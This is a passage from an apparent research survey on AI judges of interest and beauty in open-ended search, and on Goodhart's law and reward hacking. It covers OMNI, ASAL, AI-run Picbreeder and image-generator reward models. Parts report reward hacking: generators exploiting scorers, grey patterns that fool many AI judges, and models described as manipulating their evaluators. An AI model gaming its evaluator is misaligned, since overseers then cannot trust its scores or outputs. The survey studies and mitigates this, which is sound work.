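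$$0.64 \times 66\% + 0.36 \times 50\% \approx 60\%.$$

Some of the disagreement comes from the workers, who earned one cent per pair and often explained their choice with a word like "nice". At least four of the five workers agreed on 56.3 percent of the pairs, but random choices would produce that much agreement on 37.5 percent. Where at least four workers agreed, GPT-4o matched the majority 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for a predictor built from Flickr users' favourites.

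Abdullahu and Grabner also trained two small ranking models, one on the workers' choices and one on GPT-4o's. On new pairs, the first model predicted the workers' choices 77.5 percent of the time and the second 73.4 percent. For everyday photographs, GPT-4o's answers were nearly as useful for training as the workers' own, provided that the ones that depended on order were removed first.

### OMNI

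In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed guiding open-ended search with a language model's judgments of what is interesting. Their system, OMNI, uses these judgments to choose what an agent in a simulated world should practise next. They argued that formulas for novelty and interest are prone to Goodhart failure, in which an agent raises its score without doing anything new or interesting. They expected a language model to do better because it learned what people find interesting from a vast body of human writing.

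OMNI combines this notion with learning progress. For each task $i$, it keeps a running average of the agent's recent success rate, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a second average that follows the first more slowly, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. Learning progress is the gap between them,

$$L_i = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|,$$

where $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

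The language model then reads which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. In simplified form, the chance of practising task $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{m_i L_i}{\sum_j m_j L_j},$$

with $m_i = 1$ for an interesting task and $m_i = 0.001$ for a boring one. Suppose ten interesting tasks and ninety boring ones all show the same learning progress. Without the language model, boring tasks take up 90 percent of the training. With it, they take up 0.9 percent.

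The table gives the median number of tasks agents learned. A task counts as learned when the success rate reaches 20 percent in the first two environments and 60 percent in the kitchen.

| Environment | Learnable or available tasks | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft | 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
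| AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

These improvements are large, but they required only a modest amount of taste. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting and made 90 boring ones by changing the quantities, as in "collect 7 wood". They gave the language model worked examples and asked it for "interestingly different" skills. The model did almost as well as an oracle representing perfect judgement, which shows that it can recognise repetition. Further tests with combined tasks and reworded duplicates gave similar results.

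In the kitchen environment, OMNI's language model proposed the tasks, while the other methods drew theirs at random. Most random tasks were too hard, so part of OMNI's lead there probably came from proposing feasible ones.

The Crafter experiment also did not test whether the judge would remain reliable under optimisation. The language model sorted a fixed list, and nothing in the system searched for tasks that would mislead it. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to reveal flaws once it becomes a target. They warn that if developers trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, those ratings might stop being a good sign of interest. They propose to keep correcting the model with new human judgements, which brings back some of the human labour that the AI judge was meant to save.

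### Tasks written as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list and let language models write new tasks as computer code. Their system repeats the following steps:

1. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, both solved and failed, and describes a new task in words.
2. A language model writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and the end of the task, with up to five attempts to fix errors.
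3. A further interestingness check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.
4. A small simulated robot practises the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has solved.
5. A separate piece of generated code tests whether the robot succeeded. If not, the system revises the task and tries again, up to a limit. It stores the task whether or not the robot eventually succeeds.

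The extra check is needed because the model that proposes a task sees only a small part of the archive. The check relies on the observation that judging a proposal is often easier than making a good one.

In one run that Faldor and colleagues describe, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected only one task. The robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then combined the two. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

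To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues placed the generated tasks on a two-dimensional map of their descriptions and code. OMNI-EPIC covered significantly more of the map than a version without the interestingness checks and prompts. Their second measure counts tasks that are suitably difficult, eventually solved, and interesting according to a language model. OMNI-EPIC also scored higher on this measure, but the result is partly circular because the system had selected its tasks with the same kind of judge.

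It is uncertain whether such a judge can recognise what is interesting about things people have never written about. Faldor and colleagues searched online for some of the generated environments and did not find them. They suggest that a growing archive could help the model judge further beyond its training data, but leave this for future research. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that agents of this kind rely on a model's judgement of what is interesting without comparing it with what people select.

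### An image-text model as the observer

A vision model can guide a search without producing explicit judgements. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu et al., 2024) uses CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a picture and a matching description have similar vectors. The paper's method, ASAL, searches simulations in which simple rules may produce lifelike behaviour, such as Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.

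Let $\theta$ be the settings of a simulation. CLIP converts the simulation's picture after $T$ steps into a vector $z_T(\theta)$, and a written description into a vector $w_T$. The product $\langle a,b\rangle$ is high when the vectors $a$ and $b$ are similar. ASAL can search in three ways.

To find a target, it looks for the simulation that best matches the description:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_T\,\langle z_T(\theta), w_T\rangle.$$

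To find an open-ended simulation, it compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same run and makes that similarity as low as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\langle z_T(\theta), z_{T'}(\theta)\rangle\right].$$

To map the range of possible behaviours, it looks for a whole set of simulations, each unlike its nearest neighbour:

$$\{\theta_0^*,\ldots,\theta_n^*\} = \arg\min_{\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,T}\left[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta}\langle z_T(\theta), z_T(\theta')\rangle\right].$$

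The target search, given the descriptions "one cell" and then "two cells", found a rule that makes a cell copy itself. The mapping search rediscovered flocking among simulated birds and found forms resembling bacteria.

Target search is the only mode that uses words. The others are versions of novelty search that use CLIP to measure how different two results are. This should help with the noisy television, because CLIP would presumably give similar vectors to any two screens of static. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIP with raw pixels and with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. Both models gave much more varied results than pixels did, though the researchers judged this by eye. DINOv2 came close to CLIP, so a general ability to recognise shapes and textures probably mattered more than anything learned from human writing.

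Kumar and colleagues also scored all 262,144 rules of the same type as the Game of Life. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 percent for open-endedness, which is consistent with its fame. But that top 5 percent contains about 13,000 rules, so the ranking doesn't show that the score can identify the few that people would study for decades. The score also measures only novelty, whereas Hughes and colleagues require an open-ended process to be both novel and learnable.

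A person still has to write ASAL's target descriptions. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) use Gemma-3, a small vision-language model, for this instead. The model takes a video of the current simulation and proposes the next target, and ASAL adjusts the simulation to match. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting descriptions, including "a microbe" and "a pepperoni pizza".

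When each round aimed only at the newest target, the simulations jumped between unrelated forms. The open-endedness score (1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier picture) rose by an average of 0.009 between the first round and the last, from a typical level of about 0.05. When each round had to match all the targets so far, the stages followed one another more sensibly, but the average gain was only 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of these runs got stuck. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in its last four proposals, despite an instruction to be bold and creative.

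### Picbreeder without people

To test AI models as judges, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder's image-breeding program and replaced its human users with vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At the start of a session, the agent sees 100 images from the archive, divided equally among the top-rated, the best new ones, the most often continued, the latest and a random selection. It continues one of them or starts afresh. In each of 20 generations, it chooses parents from a set of 15 images, and it can switch colour on or off and change the mutation strength. At the end it publishes one image with a title. Other instances of the model rate samples of the archive from 1 to 5, and these ratings determine which images later agents see as top-rated. Ten agents work at once. Each condition ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated with six random seeds.

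Earle and colleagues wanted agents without an explicit objective, but they instructed the agents to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", which is itself an objective. The instructions also fix the length of a session, because agents that could publish whenever they liked did so almost at once, often with minor variations on the same picture. Human sessions varied widely in length, with a median of 11 generations and a maximum of 765.

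Four metrics compare the resulting archives:

- Semantic recall measures how well the best-matching image in the archive fits each of 1,824 names of things.
- Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread out in a vision model's space of possible pictures.
- Semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for the images.
- Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree branches.

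In the default condition, the agent remembers one previous step, has no special personality and makes every choice itself. Each of the other conditions in the table changes one thing, except full memory, which also adds a request to publish something new.

| Who or what chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
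| Default agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agent with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Agent with ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Agent with full memory | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Agent with a quarter of its choices made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
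| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The default agents made more recognisable images than chance did, but their archives were no more visually varied. The agents kept returning to the same favourites, filling the archives with dozens of similar foxes and fishbones. This is mode collapse, in which a generator's output shrinks to a few repeated results. Here the repetition came from the judge, because the generator was random mutation, which had no bias toward those images.

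Giving agents more memory of their past work did not consistently prevent this. One step of memory helped a lot, because agents with none often published exact duplicates. But with ten steps, visual coverage fell to 0.512, and several runs produced many nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a longer history leads the agent to keep agreeing with its own earlier choices. Full memory raised variety again, but those agents were also asked for novelty, which may explain the increase, and their images became more abstract and noisy.

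Replacing a quarter of the agent's choices with random ones raised both coverage scores without reducing recall. Random choices interrupt the agent's repeated selection of its favourites. More randomness made the images less recognisable. A few recognisable forms still appeared when all parents during a session were chosen at random and the model only chose which archive images to continue and rated the results.

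### A thousand personalities

Picbreeder's users also differed from one another. To imitate this, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 short character traits and gave each session one at random. One agent looked for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke, and another acted like a coal miner digging for a gem.

Personality prompts don't always change a model's taste. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman of a certain age from a certain continent, and it made the same choices under all eight descriptions on the 116 pairs of everyday photographs that the researchers could compare. The traits in the Picbreeder experiment had a much stronger effect, perhaps because they described what to look for.

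Using ten personalities slightly reduced visual coverage. Each agent could usually find a suitable earlier image and continue from it, so an agent looking for the colour of terracotta produced a long series of plain reddish rectangles. With 1,000 personalities, an agent was unlikely to find a suitable image and had to start from another agent's image. Visual coverage rose to 0.665, close to the 0.681 for humans, and semantic coverage slightly exceeded the human figure.

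These archives also contained busy, mostly grey patterns that a person can't interpret. Such patterns made up between 10 and 20 percent of the images and were almost absent from the other conditions. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a vision model to report things that people don't see. An agent told to look for jealousy or campfire smoke may find it in a dense enough pattern, and the next agent may find something else there. If so, the search had found images that satisfied many AI judges at once by exploiting a shared weakness.

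### Similar scores, different archives

Earle and colleagues find the human archive visibly more varied, refined and evocative than anything the agents produced, although the best scores are nearly equal. The way visual coverage works explains much of this. The program picks 100 representative images $C$ from the archive $A$, each time adding the image furthest from those it already has. The score is the distance from the worst-represented image to its nearest representative:

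$$r = \max_{x \in A}\; \min_{c \in C}\; d(x,c).$$

A score of 0.665 guarantees that the archive contains 101 images that are all at least 0.665 apart, but the other 1,899 could all be copies of the same image. The score also doesn't measure quality. If 10 to 20 percent of the images are uninterpretable patterns, those 200 to 400 images could help raise the score.

The 1,000 personalities' score of 0.665 is 98 percent of the human result, but random choices already reach 0.612. The personalities therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between chance and people, and some of that gain may have come from the unreadable patterns.

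The semantic metrics have similar problems. Recall needs only one good match for each name, and the agents, unlike the users, were told to make recognisable objects. Semantic coverage depends on captions by the model that chose most of the images. If Gemini interprets a grey pattern as campfire smoke when choosing images, it may also give the pattern a distinctive caption. Tree balance is highest for chance alone, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a better archive.

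The claim that the human archive is richer is based on the researchers' own judgement, not a blind comparison, and they recommend user studies to check it. They give one example of the difference, from the ancestors of two similar cars. The published ancestors of the car that people bred were a face, an eye and a frog. The agents' car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. People kept good images of unrelated things, while the agents mostly stayed with cars once they had seen a car part.

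The agents did breed a skull, though it was less refined than the human-bred one. Woolley and Stanley's search by similarity to a target never produced one. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. AI judges also cost money, unlike volunteers. An archive of about 10,000 images costs around $10,000 in model fees when the agents have full memory.

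### Scores and contests

An AI judge can give each candidate an absolute score or choose between two at a time. In *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, Krol and McCormack compared these methods using a professional artist's own software, which draws abstract looping lines from 17 settings. The artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 drawings, and the AI judge then ranked the same drawings with each method.

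The absolute method, CLIP-IQA, compares the image with two opposite phrases, such as "good design" and "bad design". If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the image's similarities to the positive and negative phrases, its score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but the contest is between two descriptions of one image, not between two images.

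For the pairwise method, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B acted as an experienced art critic and chose the more artistic drawing in each of the 4,950 possible pairs. Glicko, a rating system for competitive games, turned the wins and losses into a ranking. The model had to describe both drawings and give a reason before choosing. Without that requirement, its rank correlation with the artist fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

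| Method | Rank correlation with the artist | Shared drawings in the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older measure of complexity | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | About 2 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 0 | About 1 | About 9 |
| Pairwise contests | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

(Krol and McCormack report the overlap as a ratio, from which the numbers of shared drawings follow.)

A judge can reach a correlation of 0.80 with the artist and still be poor at picking the artist's favorites. An overlap of one drawing between two top tens is what random picks from the 100 drawings would give on average. The set included many messy drawings, so a method could get a high correlation by placing those near the bottom, even if its ranking of the good ones had little to do with the artist's. A search keeps and breeds from the drawings at the top of the ranking, where both methods were weakest.

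The contests took 16 minutes to rank 100 drawings, while CLIP-IQA took less than a second. Using half of the pairs halved the time and barely changed the result. The artist still preferred the contests for evolving new drawings, because the results followed the prompt more closely. Asking for butterflies in the contests produced shapes that resembled them, whereas asking CLIP-IQA for insect-like forms made little visible difference. Contests also limit the effect of a single mistake, since a drawing's rank depends on many comparisons.

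The search still drifted. After several generations, the drawings often became too dark and dense, and telling the model to avoid density didn't fully solve the problem. The model could usually recognise a poor drawing in a fixed set, but its repeated choices over generations led towards drawings the artist didn't want.

### Reading taste from inside a model

An AI judge's answer may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the images. In AutoDiscovery, asking a language model whether a hypothesis was surprising worked much worse than measuring how the model's beliefs changed. In *Machine Neuroaesthetics Is Advancing Computational Creativity*, Hu proposes going further and reading aesthetic judgements from a model's internal activity.

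In the simplest version, a researcher shows the model examples that have some quality, such as tension in music, and others that lack it. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers inside the model when it processes $x$. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, and a new item's score is how far its activity points that way:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x).$$

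Hu's procedure starts with finding such a direction. The researcher then changes the activity along $v$ and checks that the output changes as expected, which tests whether the model uses the direction. Next, the researcher looks for the same quality in other models, compares the scores with ratings from people in different cultures, and finally uses the direction to steer what a model generates.

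Hu cites work by Anthropic that found 171 emotion concepts inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main dimensions correlated with the pleasantness and intensity that psychologists use to map human emotions, at about 0.81 and 0.66. Strengthening or weakening individual emotions changed the model's behaviour. Other researchers found a direction for creativity in Llama-3 and used it to assess creative writing better than a prompted judge did. Researchers have also used similar methods to locate genre and timbre in music models, and style and lighting in image models.

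This is good evidence that models represent many ingredients of aesthetic judgement. It is weaker evidence that they contain a usable representation of beauty or interest, since a model can represent sadness or brushwork without representing whether a painting is good. A direction also depends on the examples chosen to define it. If the "beautiful" examples are famous paintings and the others are obscure, $v$ may measure fame rather than beauty. Hu acknowledges that different ways of dividing up the same model's activity give different features, and that some concepts follow curves that a single direction can't capture.

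Hu also warns that every proposed use of these scores is a Goodhart hazard. A generator trained to raise $s(x)$ may find images that score highly without having the quality, much as the Picbreeder agents seem to have found patterns that suited many personalities. If developers train the same model that supplies $h(x)$, the training may also change what the direction used for scoring represents. To guard against these problems, Hu suggests monitoring many named features separately instead of adding them into one score. A composer could then see that a piece was gaining tension but losing variety, even if the change might raise a single combined score.

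## What happens when a proxy for taste is optimised

Hu's warning about aesthetic scores is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this more simply, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. Many measures stay useful as targets, at least for a while. How long a score for beauty or interest stays useful depends on what kind of errors it makes and how strongly the search selects for high scores.

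### Agreement that breaks under pressure

A Goodhart failure starts from a proxy that works. Among ordinary candidates, higher scores go with higher value. As the optimisation pressure grows, the link weakens, and the value of what the search selects levels off or falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the fall. Let $J(\lambda)$ be the true value reached at pressure $\lambda$, with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. The drop is

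$$J(1) - \max_{\lambda} J(\lambda).$$

If value starts at 0.3, peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the drop is $-0.3$.

Other faults in a scorer don't depend on pressure in this way. Random noise in a judge's ratings averages out as more ratings are collected. A scorer that adds two points to every picture is biased but harmless. One that adds two points only to colour pictures favours them whether the search compares two candidates or two million. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an example in HPSv3, the image scorer described earlier. The prompt asked for a black-and-white film look, yet a colour image scored 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. Under the basic Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that 84 percent of people would choose the colour image. HPSv3 had this fault before it was used for training, and the training passed it on to the generator.

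Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "misspecification" for any failure of a proxy to preserve the true order of preference. This includes rewards that were never expected to track taste, such as the image file size that Black and colleagues rewarded. A Goodhart failure is a misspecification in which the proxy at first agrees with taste but loses that agreement under optimisation, so a test on ordinary candidates may miss it.

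A stricter definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It requires a proxy $\tilde r$ that correlates with the true reward $r$ under some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the untrained generator. Reward hacking then means that the best policy by the proxy does worse than that reference:

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

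The example above has a Goodhart drop but doesn't meet this definition. Training went on too long, but value still rose overall, from 0.3 to 0.5.

### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever else affects it. A magazine that prints the photograph rated highest by three readers is selecting partly for quality and partly for luck in the ratings. *Embedded Agency* rates this mechanism the easiest to deal with, because an editor who knows how noisy the ratings are can use Bayes' rule to lower their estimate of the winner's quality.

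Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it correlated with taste. Among holiday photographs, the more colourful may well be better, but a program that keeps raising the saturation will soon leave that range and produce neon skies.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In that case, padding an answer doesn't improve it. Similarly, careful photographers tend to own good cameras, so a scorer may learn that high resolution predicts a good picture and then rate a dull snapshot more highly after it has been enlarged.

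Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that knows about the proxy and exploits it, such as a photographer who learns that a contest's software scores sunsets highly and submits one. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the language models in its experiments too weak to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues now describe models that treat the evaluator as something to manipulate. The damage doesn't require intent, though, since random mutation and repeated selection produced the unreadable grey patterns in the AI-run Picbreeder archives.

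### Value plus error

The simplest mathematical model treats the proxy score $U$ as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and normally distributed with average 0, with a variance of 1 for the value and $\varepsilon^2$ for the error. A candidate with score $u$ then has expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

If a proxy's error varies as much as the true value does, about half of a high score's margin above the average is luck. The other half reflects real value, so a stricter search still finds better candidates on average, though they tend to be worse than their scores suggest. This is the mildest form of regressional Goodhart.

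A second scorer is exactly right, except that it gives an enormous random score to one candidate in 10,000. The table shows, for each scorer, the average value of the candidate it scores highest out of $n$. Value is measured in standard deviations from the average candidate.

| Candidates | Perfect scorer | Scorer with normal errors | Scorer with rare huge errors | Chance that a huge error wins |
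|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.48 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.93 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.42 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 0.00 | Over 99.9% |

With 100,000 candidates, the search does no better than picking one at random.

On random pairs, the scorer with normally distributed errors picks the better candidate 75 percent of the time, and the scorer with rare huge errors picks it 99.99 percent of the time. A standard test would strongly favour the second scorer, but the first is much better for a search through 10,000 candidates. HPSv3's accuracy of 76.9 percent on its main test therefore gives little indication of what happens when a long search maximises its score.

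### How the tail decides

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove how the outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the chance of very large errors shrinks. An error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0,$$

so that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They assume at first that error and value are independent, and look at the candidates with the highest scores.

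- If value and error are both normal, the correlation between score and value among the top candidates does fall to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, value rises with the score up to a point and then stays level. More selection is useless but does no harm.
- If value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, value rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the average for candidates that nobody selected.
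- If both follow power laws, the thicker tail wins. When it belongs to the value, the proxy remains excellent however strict the selection.

The fall under a power law has a neat explanation. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high threshold, and with a power law, larger errors overshoot by more. For errors whose density falls as $x^{-\beta}$, a candidate of value $g$ that passes a high threshold $m$ has an expected score of

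$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta = 3.5$ and $m = 3$, a worthless candidate that gets through scores 5 on average and a perfect one ($g = 1$) scores 4.33, so among the finalists a higher score is a sign of lower value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a discouraging rule of thumb from the power-law case with limited value. If $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between score and value, trouble starts when the search keeps a smaller share of candidates than about

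$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}.$$

With a correlation of 0.99, the search can safely keep the top 14 percent of candidates, but no fewer. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.80, roughly the correlation between Krol and McCormack's AI judge and the artist, the limit would be 75 percent, so the search could discard only a quarter of the candidates. This comparison is loose because theirs was a rank correlation and nobody has measured the tail of the judge's errors. The search can also safely be much more selective when value also has a long tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm began when the search kept about one candidate in 4 million, whereas the rule would have put the limit at one in 256.

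When a proxy's error depends on a candidate's true value, optimising the proxy can make the results worse rather than merely fail to improve them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, yet the expected value of the winners falls without limit. This happens because the error distribution has the longest tails for the worst candidates. Image scorers could plausibly have this property, because badly broken pictures are rare in the collections people compare, so scorers have few examples to learn from.

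*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of score and value among the top scorers | Average value of the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some limit short of the maximum |
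| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

For normal value and error, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, they find that the average value above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If value varies more than error, this always rises with $m$, so the outcome is benign however the two depend on each other. If error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with value, $a+c$ can be negative. But $a+c$ is also the covariance between score and value, so such a proxy is negatively correlated with value from the start. Under normal distributions, a proxy can therefore be misspecified, but it can't work at first and then become harmful.

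Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of the strong form, in which low value makes large errors more likely. The average value of the winners shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ is now the exponent of the error's tail. Doubling the threshold $m$ divides this average by 4 if $b = 3$ and by 8 if $b = 4$, so value falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

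### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Is there a proxy that no amount of optimisation can turn against its purpose? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

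They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms matter equally, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is not, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally, ignoring differences in their value, is safe when the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen.

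Their main theorem covers policies that can vary continuously. On any set of policies that contains an open region, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all those policies identically or one of them is constant across the set. Restricting the search to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open regions.

A proxy that ranks images correctly is sufficient for choosing one from a list, but it can still rank generators incorrectly. Suppose three images have true values of 10, 6 and 0 and proxy scores of 10, 4 and 0, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A generator that always produces the middle image has a value of 6 and a score of 4. One that produces the best or the worst image with equal chance has, on average, a value of 5 and a score of 5. The second generator gets the higher score even though its true value is lower.

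The example also shows how strict the definition is, since training that fully maximised this proxy would produce the best image every time. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

For a finite set of policies, they prove that there is always a safe, non-trivial proxy whose ranking of the policies differs from the true reward's. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem slightly by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case. Filtering a fixed list of finished images is a finite problem of this sort. However, the proof constructs the safe proxy by altering the true reward until two policies tie, so it gives no method for finding one without knowing the true reward.

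### From the 2022 curves to 2026

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the rise and fall a standard object of study. Its experiments used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised a language model against those. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

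where KL measures how far the output has moved from the starting model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep. Because the gold standard was also a model, the curves show what happens to agreement between two models, and people's judgement may part company with the proxy earlier or later.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in simpler settings, where they could calculate the true reward. They built grid worlds, decision trees and random environments, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies at increasing distances from it. A Goodhart drop occurred in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, so it is common but far from inevitable, at least for proxies with random errors.

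They explain the drop geometrically. In a room where true reward increases to the north and the proxy increases to the north-east, walking north-east raises both. If you then reach a wall that runs east and slightly south, sliding east along it still raises the proxy but lowers true reward, because you are also moving south. The walls represent limits on what policies can do, and the chance of such a turn goes up as a search runs into more of them.

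### What image generators learn to exploit

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. One was HPS, an older relative of HPSv3 that predicts which images people prefer. Two others, GDino (an object detector) and ORM (a vision-language model trained for this task), checked whether the image matched the prompt.

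Optimising for HPS produced vivid backgrounds and strong colours until the pictures looked oversaturated, and objects lost their proper shapes and positions. Scores on other measures collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Optimising for GDino or ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. The objects were easy to detect, but the pictures were less varied and less realistic. All the rewards allowed structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

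Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier improvement on both measures, but the images still had oversaturated colours and structural faults. An ensemble works when one scorer detects what another misses, so Hong and colleagues tested whether any of the scorers could detect structural faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
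|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS performed close to chance and GDino usually scored both images the same, so adding their scores could not have solved the problem. Aesthetic Score, the kind of predictor that Black and colleagues used as a reward, scored the flawed image higher more than half the time.

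ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the relative probability of "no" as the score:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

An automatic procedure uses about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. It collects the examples that the model gets wrong with the current wording, has a language model suggest why, rewrites the question, and keeps the versions that work best.

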